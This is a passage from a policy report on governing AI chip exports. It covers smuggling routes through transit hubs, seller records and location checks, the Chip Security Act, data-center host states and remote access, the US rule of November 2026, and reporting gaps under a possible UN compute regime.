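If the smugglers spread their chips evenly across the three hubs, the hubs catch 42 percent of the chips. If the smugglers all learn to use hub C, the hubs catch 5 percent, even though two of the three are as good at catching chips as before.

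If hub A improves until it intercepts 90 percent and the smugglers still use all three hubs evenly, the total caught rises from 375 to 465. If they all use hub C, the total stays at 45 despite the money spent at hub A. Raising hub C's interception rate from 5 to 30 percent would increase that total from 45 to 270, because the smugglers would still have no weaker hub to use.

Real smugglers probably fall somewhere between the two extremes, because they need a forwarder, a front company and perhaps a friendly data center, and cannot set these up quickly in a new country. If half of the 900 chips went through hub C and the other half were spread evenly, the hubs would catch 210. Improving hub A to 90 percent would then raise the total to 255, half the gain it would bring if nobody switched.

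The evidence on how readily smugglers switch routes is mixed. When China suspended imports of North Korean coal in 2017, North Korea rerouted coal to other countries. Malaysian customs said the chip syndicate had chosen Malaysia to avoid restrictions on moving the servers to their next destination. But the syndicate seems to have returned to the same airport after losing 72 servers there. It may have had no good alternative, or may have been getting enough shipments through to cover its losses.

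National reports would only partly help to find hub C. They could show that a country requires no permit for chips in transit, which is a good reason to suspect that its controls are weak. They would not show the interception rate, because a customs service does not know how many crates it missed. Publishing the reports could also help smugglers see which hubs require no permit. A committee could reduce this risk by keeping the answers on transit confidential, as the Iran committee did with reports when states asked, but then outsiders could not check them.

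The example also shows why a high overall reporting rate could be misleading. If 185 countries filed excellent reports on AI chips and one well-connected hub did not, smugglers could route their chips through that hub. A missing report from a Pacific island with no direct cargo flights to China would matter far less.

### Sellers' records and location checks

A regime on AI chips might not need reports from states. Thousands of companies make valves and carbon fibre, but Nvidia and a few competitors design nearly all advanced AI chips. These designers know who bought each batch, so a regulator could get its information from them instead of waiting for 190 governments to report.

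The Megaspeed case supports this argument. The evidence that 50,000 chips might be missing came from import records and Nvidia's own inventory, not from any government's report. Nvidia has since begun requiring "neoclouds", companies that buy AI chips in bulk and rent out the computing power, to hand over customer lists before it allocates any chips, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, which cites The Information.

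But a seller's records become less reliable with every resale. Nvidia often sells to server makers such as Gigabyte, which sell to distributors or data centers that may sell again. The buyer may also be a shell company. The indictment in the Super Micro case describes a company that ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and brokers then allegedly sent most of them to China.

Inspections by the seller do not always prevent diversion. Epoch AI's list includes a $120 million order for 2,400 chips that was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to confirm that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 chips as diverted.

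A chipmaker also has no legal power to open a container or seize its contents. It can refuse further sales, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, but by then the chips may be gone. Only Malaysian customs officers could hold the servers at Kuala Lumpur airport. Sellers' records may therefore be more useful than state reports for detecting missing chips, but recovering them still requires a state to act.

Chips that can prove their location would remove some of these problems. In most designs, the chip exchanges signals with a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that even the best methods are accurate only to about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

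That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, the distinction that matters most, but not always enough to tell neighboring countries apart. Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, which has many data centers, are on opposite sides of a narrow strait. Officials in either country might be unable to tell from the signal alone whose law applied to the chip.

It is also hard to tell why a chip has stopped responding. It may be broken, in storage, switched off for repairs or on its way to China. Someone has to check in person, and unless the owner lets them in, they will need legal authority from the country where the chip was last located.

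On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The company also plans on-site checks, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). Nvidia has given no start date. Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported.

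The US Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to impose some way of locating or counting advanced AI chips after their export. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the act to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not by 4 December.

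The industry disagrees about whether the checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more plausible.

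The act could also be weaker than its supporters hope. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on the text that a House committee passed in March, Rehman (2026) points out that the Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including signals from the chip and periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a buyer who knows the date can arrange what the inspector will see. The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that this is a real danger.

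Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the license before the chip could connect. If that worked, a stolen or smuggled chip would be of little use to its buyer even if customs officers never found it. The requirement would also let the government that issued the licenses switch off computers in other countries, and data-center states would probably want a say in how it used that power.

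## Data-center states and remote access to computing power

Smugglers have to get a chip across a border, which gives customs officers at least one chance to find it, but a customer can rent a chip without moving it. In a hypothetical case, an operator near Johor Bahru in Malaysia lawfully imports 5,000 H100s, declares them correctly and installs them. Two years later, a company registered in Singapore rents 2,000 of them online. Its parent is in a country whose firms may not use such chips, and the parent's engineers log in from there. Malaysian customs has an accurate record of the shipment and no sign that anything is wrong.

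With remote access, a customer in one country uses chips in another over a network, so no chip crosses a border. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power, described the difficulty this creates for controls in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025. He said that AI chips, unlike weapons, don't have to be in the user's basement, because a company can build a data center anywhere and use it remotely.

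Chinese companies have been unable to import advanced American chips directly since 2022, and have reportedly turned to data centers in Southeast Asia where such chips could legally operate (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Many were probably using a gap in the rules rather than breaking them.

If a UN regime on AI chips covered remote access, it would need information from data-center states, meaning the countries that host large AI data centers, regardless of who owns or rents them. Nobody has written a reporting form for such a regime, but the main items are fairly easy to guess.

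### What a host state would have to know

The table lists six items and the law and office most likely to supply each. The last column is a rough judgment, since nobody seems to have surveyed national laws on this.

| Item | Law and office | Closest item in the North Korea sanctions | Can most states collect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Planning law; local authority or investment agency | Closing North Korean bank branches | Yes |
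| Operators | Company law; company registry | Freezing the assets of listed companies | Yes, but often not the ultimate owner |
| Power draw | Electricity law; grid company or energy regulator | Oil deliveries, reported every 90 days | Usually |
| Chip numbers | Customs law; customs service | Controls on listed goods | Only when the chips arrive |
| Tenants | Customer-identification rules for cloud companies; trade or communications ministry | One bank account for each diplomat | Rarely |
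| Large training runs | AI law; AI regulator | None | Almost never |

Even the easier items can mislead. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country had 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That total averages 200 megawatts per data center and roughly equals peninsular Malaysia's peak electricity use, so the data centers can't be drawing that much today. A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators may sign up for far more electricity than they need to lock in the price. A host state would have to report metered use as well as contracts.

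Customs can count chips on arrival if the declaration describes them properly. The owner can then sell them to another company in the same country, and in most places no law requires anyone to tell the government.

Tenants are even harder to report on. The sanctions checklist can include a question about a diplomat's bank account because banks nearly everywhere already have to identify their customers under money-laundering laws. Most countries have no equivalent rule for companies that rent out computing power. The operator will know who pays the bill, but in the Johor example that is a company in Singapore, and the operator may never have asked who owns it.

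Training runs are the item a regime on advanced AI would probably care about most, and the operator may not know about them either. It can usually see how many chips a tenant used and for how long, which gives an upper limit. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. A tenant with 10,000 H100s for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds) could therefore perform:

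10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (5.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

That is twice the amount at which the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission about a model. But the invoice would look the same if the tenant had spent those two months running a finished chatbot for its customers. The EU rule applies to developers that put models on the European market, so Ireland would not learn from it what a foreign tenant was training in Dublin for use elsewhere.

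The United States briefly had a broader rule. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large training runs and the location and size of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Most items on the sanctions checklist concern whether a law exists, so an official can answer them from the statute book, and the answers may stay true for a decade. Most of the items here are names or quantities that can change every month. World AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If a host state grew at that rate, an accurate report would account for only about 30 percent of its capacity a year later. Most of the low-income states that reported on North Korea did so only once, and a single report would be close to useless for tracking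 computing power.

A UN form would also have to specify which government reports a foreign-owned data center. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate activities on a country's territory from those of firms headquartered there, and point out that neither connection by itself gives the government control. Malaysia can inspect a data center in Johor, but the customer contracts may be in Seattle. The committee would count the same chips twice if both Malaysia and the United States reported them, and miss them if each left the reporting to the other.

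### What published proposals would require

Several researchers have proposed international agreements on AI computing power in which most reporting would start with companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that chip owners or data-center operators register their chips and where they are located with a central regulator, and update the entry after every sale. It also proposes a second registry for data centers that have no AI chips but could hold them later. It suggests a threshold of about one megawatt, enough to power roughly 1,000 H100s.

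That threshold is low enough to cover the data center in the Johor example, but it would also cover thousands of other sites, possibly tens of thousands. The proposal rates both registries as highly feasible within a year. This may be right for the software and the forms, but it seems optimistic for the law. A registry binds an operator in Zambia only if Zambian law makes it binding, and it took more than 17 years for all but eight states to submit first reports on resolution 1540.

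*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would move the reporting duty further up the supply chain to chip manufacturers and their suppliers, who would give production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an internationally coordinated body. Inspectors would compare these reports with factory logs, customs papers, facility records, and purchase and deployment data from the main cloud companies and users. A state's lack of an AI law would matter less because the manufacturer would already have reported the sale, but inspectors would still need permission to enter facilities.

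The most demanding of the three is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would make reporting AI chip clusters mandatory as a first step toward consolidating the chips. Since the reports could be incomplete, it would check them against supply-chain records, satellite images and electricity data. It also suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to make sure none has secretly become a data center, because smelters have the enormous power connections that a hidden data center would need.

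These checks are good at finding buildings and chips but much less useful for identifying tenants. The Johor data center looks the same in satellite images whoever is using its chips. A registry of owners and locations would have listed all 5,000 chips correctly while the banned company was using 2,000 of them. To detect this use, the regulator would need the operator's customer records or some way to verify what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a mechanism that inspectors could fit to existing chips to check their compliance while preserving the user's privacy.

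### Where the chips are

The United States has received 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 percent, including the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) places almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025, but it appears to rely on earlier Epoch AI data, so its figure isn't really independent evidence.

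China's share is the least certain of these numbers. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats estimates of Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and the country's computing infrastructure is generally opaque. Even if China's true share were double the estimate, the United States would still have most of the total.

Only 32 countries have specialized AI data centers, according to The Decoder's account of a survey by Oxford researchers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives 33 for what seems to be the same survey. The researchers looked at the customer websites of nine large cloud companies, so they would have missed private clusters not advertised for rent. They found American companies running 87 AI hubs worldwide, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

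The same researchers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, also examined how far countries can govern AI through the computing power on their territory, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. They sort countries into three groups. As *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains the terms, the "Compute North" can develop advanced AI, the "Compute South" has chips mainly suited to running finished models, and the "Compute Desert" has no meaningful AI capacity. Most countries are in the Compute Desert and would have nothing to report.

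Counting data centers would be a poor substitute for counting chips. The United States has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Euronews (2026), but many of them have little to do with AI. AI data centers also differ widely in size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

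All the main host states seem to have submitted reports. The United States and Japan have reported on both North Korea and Iran. China, Malaysia and Brazil had reported on all eight North Korea resolutions by October 2022, Singapore almost certainly had, and the United Arab Emirates had reported on five. Every European state had reported on North Korea at least once. Saudi Arabia and Thailand both reported on Iran. If data-center states behaved the same way under an AI regime, the committee would receive reports covering nearly all the world's AI chips. Its main problem would then be that a full set of reports is weak evidence of enforcement, as with China's reports on North Korea.

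A country with a small share of the world's computing power can still have a lot of it. Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total implies that China had very roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that was a tenth of the world's supply, the world had about 20 million, and a country with 1 percent had 200,000. A cluster of that size matters to a regime meant to prevent particular training runs.

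### The US rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to regulate large-scale remote access without asking host governments for reports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, set out the requirements in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A company now needs a license to supply advanced AI chips based on US technology to any data center abroad if it knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign-owned or foreign-based companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, of which China is the most important.

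The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives:

- One H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units
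- Threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each, so the 2,000 chips in the Johor example would be well over the limit if the parent company were Chinese. The rule also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, even if the chips' current owner was not involved in the original purchase. Operators already above the threshold must get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

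A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the United States considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt as long as they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster says whoever exports or transfers the chips must report. In both accounts, companies report to the US government, and the Malaysian government doesn't have to file reports.

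An earlier American program, begun in 2024, did involve host governments. The bureau offered preapproval to foreign data centers, which might have to provide details of their customers and security. The host country had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Under the new rule, the bureau says it will instead watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond by imposing import restrictions or new license requirements on those countries, or by blacklisting companies there.

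The threat seems to have had some effect. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, Malaysia's trade ministry had the national investment agency tell data-center operators to comply and not to host or serve those companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore said it was studying the rule, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Malaysia's investment agency deals with operators when they seek approval for their projects, so it could probably supply parts of a host-state report that customs couldn't.

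The US government had already asked for information about remote users in a January 2026 rule on selling some advanced chips to China. The rule requires recipients to screen their customers so that unauthorized parties can't use the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters must also list intended remote users from several countries, including Iran and North Korea, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. States don't have to provide comparable information in their UN sanctions reports.

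It is too early to know how well the November rule works, but it has some visible weaknesses. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that are linked, so a customer might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at each one. Training one large model across ten such sites would be slow and difficult, but running copies of a finished model would be easy. This part of the rule also requires a license only when the exporter has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. That gives a careless company some incentive not to look closely, although the bureau requires checks on who owns each customer.

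The legality of earlier projects is also disputed. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's assertions about it "significant but contestable". In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that did not affect existing activities at genuine data centers that otherwise complied with its rules, and operators may well argue that they relied on it.

### Would the regime fail in non-reporting states?

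The sanctions record suggests a simple argument that an AI compute regime would fail where governments don't report:

1. Non-reporting states lack the laws to control AI computing power, or the interest to enforce them.
2. Some of these states could host large AI data centers.
3. Users banned elsewhere would go there.
4. Nobody except the host government could stop them.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but the argument doesn't work without it.

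The first premise is probably right about the laws. None of the 23 non-reporting states that Atwood and colleagues identify has an export law covering dual-use goods, so few are likely to have a more specialized law on cloud tenants. But this hardly distinguishes them from other states. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that only a handful of countries, mostly in the Global North, were involved in governing computing power at all. Many governments that file every sanctions report also could not name the tenants in their data centers.

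Governments' interest in the rules is less predictable. Most non-reporting states probably ignored the North Korea sanctions because the sanctions seemed to have little to do with them, but no government would feel that way about a billion-dollar data center in its own country. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A government with that much at stake will pay attention to the rules, but it may also want to protect its data centers' tenants. A small, poor host would probably be more tempted to protect them than Malaysia, since a single foreign customer could account for most of its data-center business.

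Almost any country could run a cluster above the American threshold, since 1,000 H100s need one megawatt. Barbados could probably run several thousand chips. But a cluster of 100,000 would need about 100 megawatts, a large part of what Barbados generates. Bangladesh and Trinidad and Tobago have much bigger power systems and look like more plausible hosts for a cluster of that size. Libya has plenty of gas, but few investors would put several billion dollars' worth of chips in a country with rival governments.

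Some of these states would also have trouble buying the chips. The November rule restored US license requirements for three groups of countries, including those under a US arms embargo, such as Libya and Zimbabwe. Bangladesh, Barbados and Trinidad and Tobago are in none of these groups. The rule also formally ended an unenforced 2025 regulation that would have required licenses worldwide. An exporter can therefore ship to Bangladesh without a license unless it knows of a prohibited user or use. However, the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five.

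On the third premise, banned users clearly look for computing power abroad. But the Chinese companies went to places like Malaysia, which has reported on every North Korea resolution. There is no documented case of a user choosing a country because its government doesn't report to the UN. The companies wanted electricity, good networks and a legal way to use the chips. Malaysia offered all of these until November 2026, and it is much less certain where they will go now.

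The fourth premise is the weakest at present, because the supplier can refuse to sell. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so a host that loses access to American technology has few other suppliers. But a UN regime that relied on this leverage would depend on the United States being willing to use its export controls for other members' benefit, and China would probably not accept that. If the regime also limited what American companies could train, the United States would be its most important host state.

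### How fast capacity could move

About 82 percent of the chips are in two countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A regime could therefore get most of its information from those companies and a few dozen host countries, and may not need to pursue reports from all 190 governments, including that of Barbados.

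That would work well for the chips that exist today, but most of the chips in use two years from now don't exist yet, and their owners can put them somewhere else. Suppose non-reporting states have no AI chips now but attract 5 percent of all new ones, and world capacity keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 each year. The 5 percent figure is invented, and rather high for countries that have attracted so little so far.

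| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity | 100 | 330 | 1,089 |
| Capacity in non-reporting states | 0 | 11.5 | 49.5 |
| Their share | 0% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

After two years, without anyone moving existing chips, these states would still have less than 5 percent of the total, but that would be about half as much computing power as the whole world has today.

A country can become a major data-center host quickly, as Malaysia did. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to CNA, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described it as on track to become the world's third-largest data-center country by 2026. Singapore contributed to this growth when it stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much power and land, and developers built across the strait in Johor instead.

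Few non-reporting states have Malaysia's advantages. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models investment decisions and finds that how quickly a data center can get power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A country with frequent blackouts can't make up for them with cheap land. Developers turned away from Johor may therefore prefer the Gulf, where governments are offering energy and capital.

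Bitcoin mining gives a rough upper limit on how fast computing hardware can move between countries. When China banned mining in mid-2021, miners moved their machines abroad, and Kazakhstan's share of world mining roughly doubled within months. Kazakhstan then ran short of electricity and cut off many of the miners. AI servers are harder to relocate because they need better cooling and networks, and their owners usually want a stable country for such expensive equipment.

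The November rule may soon provide better evidence. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". A property consultant in Johor was more optimistic and said that investors had become more selective but had not left. If projects are canceled, it will be useful to track where the chips go instead.

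Much also depends on whether regulators can respond within the year or two it may take to open a new data center. The Commerce Department published the text of its rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later, but Heim had publicly described the gap 22 months earlier. The number of states that had never reported on North Korea took about 15 years to halve.
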